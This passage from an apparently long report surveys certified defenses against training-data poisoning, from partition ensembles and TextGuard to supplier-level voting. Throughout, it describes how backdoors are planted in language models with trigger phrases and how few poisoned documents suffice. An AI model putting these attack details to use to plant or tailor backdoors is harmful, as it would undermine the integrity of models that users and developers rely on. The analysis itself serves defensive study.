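As with images, an ensemble may resist real attacks well beyond its certified radius. TPA was tested for this by poisoning about 10% of the preference data. In the poisoned comparisons, the prompt ended with a fixed trigger phrase, and the preferred answer mentioned a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. The test measured how much more often the model mentioned the subject in response to the trigger than a model trained on clean data did.

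The ensemble of 20 did better than a single model in every comparison. In the worst case for OLMo-1B, the subject appeared 48.9 percentage points more often with a single model and 5.7 points more often with the ensemble. For Qwen1.5-4B, the largest effect fell from 40.5 points to 2.9.

Outvoting a few bad partitions cannot explain this, because with a tenth of the data poisoned, nearly every partition would contain poison in about the same proportion. A likelier explanation is that each base model learned the backdoor less well. The developers trained each base model for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, to keep the total amount of training equal. Voting on every token may also have filtered out the subject when the base models brought it up at different points in the answer. An attacker who planned for an ensemble might do better, and the certificate does not rule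 that out.

Other work on preference data gives guarantees about training, not about the model's answers. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) covers an attacker who reverses up to a fixed number of comparisons. One of its methods removes that number of the highest-impact comparisons before training, and another gives high-impact comparisons less weight. Both have a proven limit on how far the attack can push the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, away from its clean value. A buyer can't use this limit to determine whether a particular answer would have been the same without the attack.

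### The pre-training data

In TPA's experiments, the certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. As with image models that share a pre-trained network, the buyer has to trust whoever pre-trained the starting model and everyone who supplied the data for it.

Extending the certificate to pre-training data would mean pre-training a separate model on each partition. If a developer split ten trillion tokens of text into 20 partitions, each base model would get 500 billion tokens, and the ensemble could certify against at most ten inserted documents. In an experiment by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Certifying against that many would take at least 500 partitions, leaving each model with at most 20 billion tokens.

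Pre-training a separate model on each partition need not take more compute than pre-training one model on the whole collection, if the models are the same size and each is trained only on its own share. But every base model would be much weaker, because language models depend on large amounts of text for their general ability. A fine-tuned classifier can get by on 100 examples because it has already learned the language in pre-training, whereas these base models would have no earlier training to rely on.

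Running the ensemble would also take a lot of memory and compute. Base models made with LoRA share one large set of parameters and differ only in their add-ons, but separately pre-trained models share no parameters, so the system would have to store 500 complete models and run all of them for every token. Mohgaonkar and colleagues, whose experiments used small images, already describe the number of networks needed for very deep partitioning as prohibitive.

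### Triggers in text

The TPA paper lists triggered backdoors and attacks through the prompt as open problems. As with photographs, the buyer would have to compute certificates for every live prompt, and even those would not guarantee that adding a phrase to the prompt leaves the answer unchanged.

For text classifiers, *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) covers the trigger itself. It divides up the words within each training text instead of dividing up the set of texts. A hash assigns every word in the vocabulary to one of m groups. Each training text then becomes m shorter texts, one per group, all with the original label, and each base model trains on the shorter texts from its own group. At test time, the system splits the input in the same way and the base models vote.

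A trigger word always falls into the same group, so it can affect only one base model, however many training texts the attacker has poisoned. Attackers can also use word order as a trigger, so TextGuard sorts the words in each group into a fixed order. TextGuard measures its radius in trigger words rather than poisoned samples. With seven groups and a vote of six to one, the lead is five, so the label is safe against any trigger of up to two words.

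Pei and colleagues compared certified accuracy for a one-word trigger on film reviews, toxic posts and news stories. With 10% of the training texts poisoned, TextGuard reached 36.2%, 60.1% and 75.0%, while Deep Partition Aggregation and bagging certified nothing. Even at 1%, those two methods certified only a few of the toxic posts. One percent of that dataset is about 58 texts, so partitioning would need at least 116 base models to outvote those the poisoned texts could corrupt, and each model would train on very little data.

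TextGuard's certified accuracy falls quickly as triggers get longer. On toxic posts, with seven groups and 10% poisoning, it was 56.2% for one trigger word, 32.2% for two and 12.3% for three. Adding groups raises the largest possible radius, but each base model receives fewer words of every text.

The guarantee does not cover wrong labels. When an attacker adds a trigger to a text and also changes its label, the proof compares the poisoned data with data that has the same wrong labels but no trigger. It shows that the trigger made no difference, but the wrong labels still go into every group. With seven groups, accuracy on toxic posts without a trigger was 76.1% when 10% of the training texts were poisoned and 39.0% when 30% were.

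The certificate also holds only if the attacker does nothing more than add trigger words or reorder the text. Pei and colleagues tested an attack that rewrites whole sentences in a particular grammatical style, which can delete words. They used a version of TextGuard that lacks the proof but is more accurate. The attack succeeded between 17.5% and 44.2% of the time, depending on the dataset and on whether the attacker changed labels.

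TextGuard requires the buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, to control all of training. Its base models start from the pre-trained language model BERT, so BERT must be clean too. The approach is hard to extend to models that write text, because a model that learned only from sorted fragments of sentences could not produce normal prose.

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method for defending against backdoors in the pre-trained model itself. The method adds noise to the model's upper layers during fine-tuning, then makes 20 noisy copies of the model. For each input, it searches for passages where small edits change the model's output most, since these may contain a trigger. It then makes random edits, concentrated on those passages, and takes a vote over the copies' outputs on the edited texts. Because the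 method doesn't require access to the pre-training data, it would be attractive to a buyer who receives a model from outside.

The proof assumes that, on inputs without a trigger, the noisy model gives the same answer as a model fine-tuned from clean pre-training. A buyer who needs the defense doesn't have that clean model, so they can't check the assumption. The size of the certificate also depends on how likely the random edits are to destroy the entire trigger, and therefore on whether the search has found it.

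The test results give further reason for caution. On film reviews, He and colleagues report an average radius of 34.87% of a text's tokens, yet one attack on BERT still succeeded 45.12% of the time. Either many of the attacked reviews had much smaller radii, or the assumption often failed. However, the method beat existing defenses in most tests, including on an eight-billion-parameter model, where the same attack succeeded 26.82% of the time. A buyer can treat these results as evidence that the defense helps against known attacks, but should not accept its radius as a poisoning certificate.

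## How many poisoned samples can be certified in practice

Defenses can usually certify fewer than ten poisoned samples when the training data are small color photographs. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation had a median certified radius of nine insertions or deletions, or 0.018% of the training set, and classified 70% of clean test images correctly. Its median radius was 20 for 39,209 images of German traffic signs and 509 for 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Later methods have raised these figures, but the large increases all require the buyer to also trust either the images themselves or a network pre-trained on other data.

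### The radii in one unit

Partition papers count an altered sample as two changes, while bagging papers count it as one. The table below gives all radii in altered samples, with partition radii halved and rounded down and bagging and label-flip radii unchanged.

This unit suits a vendor who edits images that the buyer already has on record. If the vendor only adds images or only changes labels, the original partition radius applies.

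Papers also average certified radii differently. Levine and Feizi take the median over all test images. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022), the source of the bagging figures, reports the mean over correctly classified images only. The difference matters most when accuracy is low. If a system classifies 56.6% of test images correctly, half of the whole test set equals 88% of the correctly classified images. The median over the whole test set is therefore the radius that 88% of the correctly classified images reach, which is probably well below their mean.

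| Training set | Method | Published radius | Altered samples | Clean accuracy | Also assumed clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | Partitioning, k = 3,000 | 509 | 254 (0.42%) | 93.4% | Nothing |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | Partitioning, k = 50 | 20 | 10 (0.026%) | 89.2% | Nothing |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | Partitioning, k = 50 | 9 | 4 (0.008%) | 70.2% | Nothing |
| CIFAR-10 | Finite Aggregation, k = 50 | 10 | 5 (0.010%) | About 70% | Nothing |
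| CIFAR-10 | Bagging | 20.7 (mean) | 20.7 (0.041%) | 56.6% | Nothing |
| CIFAR-10 | Bagging, pre-trained features | 359 (mean) | 359 (0.72%) | 90.7% | Pre-trained network |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbors, pre-trained features | 929 (mean) | 929 (1.9%) | 86.5% | Pre-trained network |
| Tiny-ImageNet (100,000) | Bagging, pre-trained features | 19.5 (mean) | 19.5 (0.020%) | 62.9% | Pre-trained network |
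| Handwritten digits | Label flips only, k = 3,000 | 645 | 645 (1.1%) | 93.9% | All images |
| Traffic signs | Label flips only, k = 400 | 176 | 176 (0.45%) | 95.8% | All images |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips only, k = 1,000 | 392 | 392 (0.78%) | 89.0% | All images |

The guarantee in every row also requires an honest trainer. The table leaves out the 219 label flips that Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10 with ten partitions, because that figure is a median over correct predictions only.

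When nothing else is assumed clean, the median number of altered images that can be certified on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly. Wang and colleagues raised it by one with overlapping partitions, and Rezaei and colleagues brought it close to ten by training 32 networks on each partition.

The traffic-sign radius of 20 insertions or deletions equals 2.2% of an average class, though it is a small share of the whole training set, which has 43 kinds of sign with about 900 images each. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, nine insertions or deletions equal 0.18% of a class.

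### What pre-trained features add

Liu and colleagues used CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the public internet, to turn each image into a list of features. They built 1,000 base models for each dataset, each a single layer trained on those features, and chose the subsample size, between 10 and 1,000 images, that gave the largest mean radius.

Adding CLIP to bagging raised the mean radius on CIFAR-10 from 20.7 altered images to 359, and accuracy from 56.6% to 90.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 200 classes, it raised the mean radius from 0.06 to 19.5, and accuracy from 7.2% to 62.9%.

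The largest radii came from an even simpler method that trains nothing. To classify a photograph, it finds the K training images with the most similar features and takes a vote among their labels. One altered image can replace at most one of these neighbors, so it narrows the winning label's lead by at most two votes, and the radius is about half that lead. If K = 3,000 and "truck" gets 2,200 votes to 300 for "building", the radius is about 950. Liu and colleagues reached a mean of 929 on CIFAR-10 with this method, though with lower accuracy than bagging.

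Adding a white patch of 2 by 2 pixels to the test images as a trigger barely changed the mean certified radius for bagging on CIFAR-10, which fell from 359 to 357.5, because a patch that small seldom changes the prediction of a base model trained on clean data. A larger patch might reduce the radius more.

Sharing one network also reduces the ensemble's training time and storage. On STL10, a set of 5,000 training images, training all the base models took about two and a half minutes and storing them took 21.5 megabytes. Fine-tuning a separate copy of CLIP for each base model took 31 minutes and 338 gigabytes, and the radius was almost the same.

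None of these radii covers poison in CLIP's own training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can poison or backdoor networks like CLIP, but they don't study the problem. The buyer therefore has to trust OpenAI and the web pages it collected data from. The median radius of 249 changes for tool calls also holds only if the pre-trained model is clean.

Sosnin and colleagues used their interval method to certify the fine-tuning of a pre-trained model on scans showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina. Training used batches of 6,000 scans. The certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until roughly 500 scans in a batch had pixel changes of about 0.02, or until 600 had wrong labels. These counts are large partly because the attacker could do so little to each scan. The original model was also an easy baseline to beat, since it had not yet been trained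 on the drusen scans. Even with no poisoning, certified accuracy on triggered scans fell below 50% when the trigger could change pixels by 0.009.

Most of this research still uses small images. Rose and Oprea's framework paper and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, both from 2026, report results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. About 20% of the 183 backdoor-defense papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed used the full ImageNet.

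### Why the radii are small

Adding partitions raises the k/2 ceiling on the radius but leaves each base model with less data. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 show how quickly the loss of data takes over:

| Partitions | Images per base model | Largest possible radius | Average base model accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
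| 250 | 200 | 125 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

With 1,000 partitions, at most 500 poisoned samples can be certified, but the ensemble misclassifies more than half of the test images even without poisoning, so there is no median certified radius. On traffic signs, accuracy drops sharply at a lower partition count. Doubling the partitions from 50 to 100 cut accuracy from 89.2% to 55.9% and the median radius from 20 poisoned samples to four.

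A training set of handwritten digits can be split into far more partitions and still produce an accurate vote. With 3,000 partitions, each base model trained on 20 images, about two of each digit, and classified only half of the test images correctly. But the base models made different mistakes, so their combined vote was right 93% of the time.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) shows how having very little data to divide limits certification. A graph neural network classifies items using the links between them, such as citations between papers, and an attacker can tamper with labels or links. On one citation dataset, plain partitioning into 100 parts reduced accuracy to just over 20%. Also training the base models on unlabeled items restored it to between 70% and 80%. When the attacker could tamper with both labels and links, there was only enough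 data for about ten parts, and hardly any answers could be certified against even one poisoned label or link.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Better voting rules may not raise these limits much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean samples to classify an input accurately, no defense with a training set of N samples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones.

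For a given input, let n be the smallest number of random clean samples from which some learning method finds the input's most likely label with at least a fixed probability τ. The conjecture is that for any training set size N and any learning method, some attack changes on average at most a constant times N/n samples and leaves the method no more likely to find the label than by guessing. The attacker knows how clean data are distributed and can insert and delete samples. The conjecture doesn't specify the constant, so it describes how the limit depends on N and n but not its exact value.

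Intuitively, if N/n of the N training samples are poisoned, a random group of n samples contains about one poisoned sample. A learner that needs n samples can no longer count on finding a clean group.

Wang and colleagues analyze three kinds of task. In the easiest, the learner can already sort images into the right groups and only has to learn each group's name. With 100 groups, it needs on the order of 100 samples, because it must see at least one labeled example from the relevant group. An attacker can swap the names of two groups by relabeling about 2% of the data. In the hardest, every input has an unrelated label that the learner must memorize, and the share of data an attacker must poison is also inversely proportional to the amount of data the learner needs. In the third, classes follow bell-shaped distributions around unknown centers.

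They also give a more general argument. Suppose the data could come from either of two distributions, which have different right answers for some input and a total variation distance of δ. A learner needs on the order of 1/δ samples to tell the two apart. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing a share δ of the samples on average. For a training set of 50,000 samples and a δ of 0.001, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 samples, and the attacker needs to change about 50.

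This argument gives only a minimum for n, and some tasks need far more data. Suppose annotators call a blurred shape "truck" 51% of the time and "building" 49% of the time. A learner needs roughly 2,500 labels to find the majority with reasonable confidence, so with 50,000 labels N/n is 20. But "truck" leads by about 1,000 labels, so an attacker would have to flip about 500 to erase the lead. The conjecture is a better guide for tasks where the right label is clear. Wang and colleagues proved special cases and left the general statement as a conjecture.

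If the Lethal Dose Conjecture holds, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided its base models learn as efficiently as possible. With 50,000 samples and a task for which each base model needs 1,000, the trainer can make at most 50 partitions, so the certified radius is at most 25 insertions or deletions, or 12 altered samples. If a better learning method needed only 100 samples, there could be 500 partitions and a radius of up to 250. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 50 partitions also gives each base model 1,000 images, but the median certified radius is nine, well below 25, because the base models often disagree.

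Wang and colleagues tested this by improving only the base models' training, using stronger data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each image). The base models then matched their old accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. That allowed more partitions, so the ensemble could withstand roughly twice as much poisoning on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as much on traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy. Applying these gains to the original medians would give about 18 insertions or deletions on CIFAR-10 and about 60 on traffic signs.

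Pre-trained CLIP features fit the same pattern. They raise the certified radius because they let a base model learn ten classes from very few examples. This lowers n in the conjecture, but only because CLIP was already trained on 400 million other samples, which the certificate does not cover.

### A thousand classes and a million images

The ratio N/n also has a practical use. Wang and Feizi call it the data-to-complexity ratio and use it to estimate how many partitions a dataset can support at a given accuracy. They tested this on the reduced version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, using up to 16 partitions:

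| Partitions | Largest possible radius (insertions or deletions) | Ensemble accuracy | Base model accuracy | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single model) | None | 52.5% | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 14.8 seconds |
| 3 | 1 | 35.9% | 32.9% | 3.7 hours | 28.9 seconds |
| 4 | 2 | 32.1% | 24.0% | 3.3 hours | 32.1 seconds |
| 7 | 3 | 26.0% | 18.6% | 3.0 hours | 47.2 seconds |
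| 9 | 4 | 23.6% | 15.4% | 2.9 hours | 58.9 seconds |
| 16 | 8 | 18.3% | 10.9% | 2.9 hours | 119.4 seconds |

Accuracy is well below 50% even with three partitions, which can certify a prediction against at most one insertion or deletion. None of these ensembles therefore has a median certified radius.

Partitioning reduces accuracy less on easier tasks. Wang and Feizi simulated an easier task by counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the system's top 100 guesses. By that measure, the single model scored 97.0% and the system with 16 partitions scored 83.2%. An agency that needs to tell trucks from buildings may therefore be able to use many more partitions than one that needs to distinguish a thousand types of equipment.

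A buyer can estimate the ratio before paying for a whole ensemble by having the trainer train a single base model on a fraction of the data and check whether it is accurate enough. That model's accuracy should slightly underestimate the ensemble's, since voting added only three to eight percentage points in this study. If 20,000 images out of a million are enough, the ratio is 50 and the radius can be at most 25 insertions or deletions. With 16 partitions, one base model took 0.2 hours to train.

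Training the whole ensemble was faster than training the single model, because Wang and Feizi made the base models smaller. Computation in most layers of a network grows with the square of the layer's width, so they divided the width by the square root of k, the number of base models. Each base model then needs about 1/k as much computation, and in theory the whole ensemble needs no more than one large model. In practice, 16 base models took eight times as long as the single model to classify the test images. The last layer, which scores 1,000 classes, shrinks only in proportion to the width, so it accounted for most of the computation. Processing more images at once reduced the difference to just under six times.

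Very large ensembles take longer to train but are still practical for small images. Based on the training times Levine and Feizi report, their 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and their 3,000 digit-recognition models took about 13.5 hours. The work could be split across several processors.

### How many poisoned samples an attack needs

A certified radius is easier to judge when compared with the number of poisoned samples that real attacks use. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured this number for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pre-trained models with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger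 phrase. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and variations in the amount of clean text.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the poison enough to stop the backdoor from working. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

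Souly and colleagues found similar results when they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, and hardly on their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned samples mattered most. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues say adversaries could infiltrate these contractors, but note that the practicality of this has been studied less than that of poisoning web data.

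The radius of nine images is a guarantee against every possible attack on a vote among 50 image classifiers, while 250 documents were enough for one attack to succeed against single language models. The ratio between the two numbers, about 28, therefore doesn't measure how far certificates fall short. A different attack might need fewer than 250 documents, so the failure with 100 doesn't make 100 a safe number. An attack on an ensemble, which Souly and colleagues did not test, might need many more.

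The experiment shows that a low percentage of poisoned samples does not by itself protect a model. A buyer of a very large dataset should ask how many samples an adversary could have poisoned. Certificates also measure poisoning by the number of samples.

Certifying an ensemble against 250 inserted documents would require dividing the largest model's 260 billion training tokens into 500 partitions, which leaves 520 million tokens for each base model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size.

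The near-constant count is consistent with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, in which the tolerable amount of poison grows with the dataset, because the conjecture limits the best possible defense and ordinary pre-training includes no defense. The conjecture also assumes a fixed task, whereas a developer who collects more text usually wants a more capable model. If that model needs nearly all the text, N/n stays close to one however large the dataset becomes.

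Wang and Feizi's ImageNet study allows a fairer comparison because the certificates and the attack concern the same data. Altering 32 images was usually enough to make the large black square work as a trigger against a single model, while 16 partitions can certify against at most four altered images. The number of images an attack needs depends heavily on the trigger. With a single-pixel square, 384 poisoned images had almost no effect on the single model, and the attack needed 1,281 to reach a 67% success rate.

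### Resistance beyond the certified radius

Defenders of these methods can reply that the certified radius greatly understates the protection an ensemble gives. The single-pixel trigger provides the best evidence for this:

| Poisoned training images | Single model | 3 partitions | 9 partitions | 16 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,281 (0.1%) | 67.36% | 15.45% | 0.96% | 0.35% |
| 3,843 (0.3%) | 80.89% | 75.04% | 16.93% | 2.13% |

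With 16 partitions, the attack almost always failed, even with more than 900 times as many poisoned samples as any certificate could cover. Wang and Feizi also cite a benchmark by Baracaldo and colleagues in which partition methods did fairly well against dirty-label and clean-label attacks. In the Targeted Partition Aggregation tests on language models, the ensemble of 20 sharply reduced the effect of poisoning a tenth of the preference data.

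Wang and Feizi again point to poisoning overfitting, in which attacks tend to work less well on smaller training sets. With 16 partitions, each base model trains on only about 80 of the 1,281 poisoned images and does not learn the trigger. If this explanation is right, much of the resistance comes from training on less data, which also lowers accuracy on clean images, and the vote adds less than it seems to.

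This resistance also depends on the attack. Against the large black square, it had almost disappeared once 384 images were poisoned. Wang and Feizi describe poisoning overfitting as an assumption about both the learning method and the attack, and they suggest that future attackers could design poison to avoid it. The attacker in their experiments picked training images at random and did not try to adapt to the partitions. A supplier who knows how the buyer trains its models might adapt, and only the certified radius holds regardless of what the supplier knows.

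## When a whole supplier is untrusted

The median certified radius for partitioning on CIFAR-10 is nine, which covers an outsider who adds nine photographs to the 50,000 training images or an annotator who flips nine labels. An annotator who labels 50 images an hour could flip nine labels in about 11 minutes.

A subcontractor that provided 10,000 of the 50,000 images could poison far more images than this radius covers. The hash would spread those images over all 50 partitions, about 200 to each, so about a fifth of every base model's training data would come from the subcontractor. Certifying against 10,000 insertions would require at least 20,000 partitions, with two or three images in each. Certificates for label flips also fall short. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some answers at 1,000 flips, but this subcontractor could flip 10,000 labels.

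Voting may still weaken a real attack of this size. Ghitu and Wicker found that it did in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), when they poisoned a tenth of a language model's preference data. But a hostile supplier could try other attacks, and no certificate would cover them.

### One vote per supplier

The buyer can instead put all of a supplier's data in one partition and train one base model per supplier. A dishonest supplier then controls only one vote, however many samples it adds, mislabels or withholds. The formula for the certified radius is the same as before, but the radius is now measured in compromised suppliers.

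With five suppliers and two competing answers, there are three possible votes:

| Vote | Worst case with one compromised supplier | Worst case with two | Compromised suppliers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 | Two |
| 4–1 | 3–2 | 2–3 | One |
| 3–2 | 2–3 | 1–4 | None |

If the votes split among three classes, the tie-breaking rule can matter. A vote of three for "truck", one for "building" and one for "bridge" tolerates one compromised supplier only if "truck" wins ties.

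A buyer who thinks at most one supplier is compromised should act on 5–0 and 4–1 votes and send the rest to an analyst. Suppose honest data would have produced a 3–2 vote for "truck", and one supplier has poisoned its data to switch its vote. The buyer sees 3–2 for "building", which has a radius of zero, so the buyer sends it to an analyst.

In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved a guarantee of this kind for federated learning, in which many devices or organizations train a shared model without handing over their data. They point out that certificates that limit the number of poisoned samples fail in this setting, because a single participant can poison all of its data. FLCert assigns participants to groups by hashing their user IDs, trains a model for each group and takes a vote among the models. The guarantee covers a limited number of malicious participants, even if they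 tamper with their part of the training computation as well as their data.

In one test, Cao and colleagues divided the MNIST digits evenly among 1,000 simulated participants in 500 groups. Certified accuracy was 81% with 100 malicious participants. Those 100 would hold about 6,000 images, whereas Levine and Feizi's defense certified predictions on the same dataset against a median of 509 inserted or deleted images. When participants held different mixes of digits, as real suppliers would, certified accuracy with 100 malicious participants was at most 74%. A single shared model was more accurate when nobody was malicious, but its certified accuracy fell to zero with one malicious participant.

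A defense buyer will have far fewer than 1,000 suppliers. The nearest comparison is a test of recognizing six activities, such as walking and standing, from the smartphone sensor data of 30 people. Cao and colleagues trained 500 models, each on data from a random pair of people, and could still certify some answers when eight of the 30 were malicious. Eight is the limit when training on pairs, because with nine malicious people, more than half of all possible pairs would include at least one of them.

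A buyer whose suppliers each provide too little data can also pair them. Five suppliers form ten pairs, so the buyer can train ten base models, each on twice as much data. One compromised supplier belongs to four of the pairs, so a 10–0 vote falls to 6–4 at worst, but a 9–1 vote could become a tie. Two compromised suppliers affect seven pairs, which is enough to overturn any vote. The buyer gets more accurate base models but can no longer tolerate a second compromised supplier.

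### Why pooled data gives less protection

Developers commonly merge all their suppliers' data and train one model on it. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that no training method can make this fully robust if it ignores which supplier each sample came from. Write α for the share of suppliers that are corrupt. For any such method there is a task that some model could perform perfectly, but on which the attacker can push the error above

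α / (8 × (1 − α))

with a probability of more than 5%. With one corrupt supplier in five, this comes to about 3%, and collecting more data does not lower it.

Konstantinov and colleagues describe a method that does keep track of suppliers. If fewer than half of the suppliers are corrupt, its error can approach the best possible as each supplier provides more data. The method compares the suppliers' datasets in pairs, measuring the largest difference in average error that any candidate model shows between them. It keeps a dataset if it is close to at least half of the others, then trains on everything it has kept. Because most suppliers are honest, a corrupt dataset can pass this test only by resembling an honest one, so it does little harm. The guarantee holds even if the corrupt suppliers collude, or if the attacker inspects every dataset before choosing which suppliers to corrupt.

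Adding suppliers does not make up for getting too little data from each. If every supplier provides m samples, an attacker can push the error of any method above α/(8m), again with a probability of more than 5%, however many suppliers there are. This limit is negligible with 10,000 samples per supplier, but it matters more if the buyer treats thousands of individual annotators as separate suppliers and each provides only a few labels.

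Like the guarantee of Steinhardt and colleagues, these results concern average error, so a backdoor that affects only rare images could go unnoticed. Konstantinov and colleagues also assume that all honest suppliers provide the same number of samples from the same distribution. A vote-based certificate is valid without either assumption, but base models trained on very different data will agree less often.

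*The poison of dimensionality* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about pooled data. In one experiment, two poisoned samples among 5,002 seriously damaged a linear model, even though training discarded the most extreme values at every step. The paper argues informally, without a full proof, that if training keeps the sources separate, security depends on the fraction of poisoning sources rather than the amount of poisoned data. It also warns that differences between honest sources make a model easier to poison.

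### What the buyer must know about its suppliers

A supplier-level certificate requires a reliable record of which supplier provided each sample. If one supplier can slip files into another's delivery, it controls two votes. Cao and colleagues group participants by user ID because participants cannot change their IDs after registering. A buyer needs an equally fixed way to identify the source of each delivery, such as a supplier signature that the buyer verifies and logs. Whoever keeps the log and trains the base models must be trustworthy, because they can change every vote.

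Each supplier must also be a separate party. Cao and colleagues mention that an attacker could simulate many smartphones on one powerful computer. Setting up fake companies is harder, but one owner of three out of five suppliers could decide every vote. The buyer can't detect this from the certificate, so it has to investigate who owns and controls each company.

Tolerating one compromised supplier takes at least three suppliers, and tolerating two takes at least five, unless the winning class has the advantage in a tie. With only that many suppliers, the vote has to be unanimous. More suppliers would allow some disagreement among the honest ones, but each supplier has to provide enough data to learn the task alone. Wang and Feizi's data-to-complexity ratio is useful for checking this. If the task needs 20,000 images, a supplier with 5,000 shouldn't have its own base model. The buyer can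 combine several small suppliers into one group, which then counts as compromised if any of its members is.

Hashing produces similar partitions, but suppliers' datasets may have little in common. One company may photograph mainly ports and another mainly deserts. A base model trained without images of snow may misclassify a truck in winter, and that error reduces the radius as much as a vote from a compromised supplier's model would. If two of five suppliers have no winter images, the vote may be 3–2, and the certificate then tolerates no compromised suppliers. The buyer can reduce this problem by ordering a similar mix of images from every supplier.

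### Large suppliers and shared subcontractors

Suppose one supplier provides 30,000 of 50,000 images and four others provide 5,000 each. With one vote per supplier, the largest has no more influence than any other. But 60% of the data then affects only one vote, and each of the other four base models trains on only 5,000 images.

Dividing the large supplier's images into six partitions would give ten base models with 5,000 images each, but the supplier would control six of the ten votes, so no certificate could protect against it. With two partitions of 15,000, the supplier would control two of six votes. A 6–0 vote would withstand that supplier alone, falling to 4–2, but could become a 3–3 tie if one of the others were also compromised. The buyer has to add up the votes each party could change and compare the total with the radius.

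The same calculation applies when two prime contractors send part of their work to one subcontractor. If the subcontractor is dishonest, it may change both contractors' votes, turning a 4–1 vote into 2–3. A buyer who knew only about the prime contractors would wrongly believe that a 4–1 vote could withstand any one dishonest company.

If the records show which samples the subcontractor handled, the trainer can remove them from both contractors' partitions and use them to train a sixth base model, so that each company again controls one vote. Without such records, the buyer can treat the two contractors as one supplier. That leaves four votes, and a unanimous result tolerates one compromised supplier, or two if ties are broken in favor of the winning class.

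These records may be hard to get, since even the public list of companies on NGA's Sequoia labeling contract is incomplete. An imagery vendor whose photographs go to all five labeling firms could tamper with every base model's training data. To limit that vendor to one vote, the buyer would have to give each labeling firm images from a different vendor.

Shared instructions and tools can also affect every vote. Suppose all five firms follow a labeling guide that tells annotators to mark trucks under tarpaulins as civilian. All five base models learn the mistake and vote 5–0, which gives a radius of two. The certificate is correct, because changing any two suppliers' data would not have changed the answer. But whoever wrote the guide could change all five votes. The buyer must therefore fully trust the guide's author, the maker of any labeling software all the firms use, and the supplier of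 any pre-trained model the base models share.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with language models to measure what happens when several sources share a fault. They fine-tune a separate model on each source's data and combine the models' predictions one token at a time. In their simplest rule, each possible next token gets the lowest probability any model gives it, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Averaging would offer less protection, because if one of two models doubles the probability of a product's name and the other leaves it alone, the average rises by half, while the minimum before rescaling does not change. The combined models then write new answers to the sources' prompts, and a fresh model trains on those answers, so the buyer has to run only that one model.

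Narang and colleagues tested four models that had all learned to classify users' requests. Some had also learned to give unsafe medical advice. They combined the models using a rule that changed the starting model's predictions only where all four agreed on the direction of the change. The resulting model gave bad medical answers 2.5% to 5.0% of the time, even when three of the four had trained on bad advice. It classified at least 86.4% of requests correctly, compared with 65.8% before fine-tuning. When the rule required only three models to agree, the number of bad answers out of 80 was one with one badly trained model, 13 with two, and 36 with three.

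Requiring unanimity can also remove useful behavior. In another test, three of four sources taught the models to end each answer with a joke. A unanimous rule removed the jokes from all 128 responses, while a rule requiring only three models to agree kept them in 104. A buyer whose suppliers cover different subjects would face the same trade-off.

The method provides no certificate. The models trained on bad medical data in these tests shared one dataset and differed only in their random seeds, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with independently collected datasets. Narang and colleagues did not test suppliers who know the rule and adapt their data to it.

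### Poisoning by leaving samples out

A supplier that selects training data can poison a model just by leaving samples out. In *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021) tested attacks that remove a few training samples to make a model misclassify one chosen input. In one set of tests, they removed 20 of 400 training images of two handwritten digits. When the attacker knew the training method, a small neural network misclassified the chosen image every time. When the attacker did not, the best attack on the same type of network succeeded 45% of the time. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of the tests.

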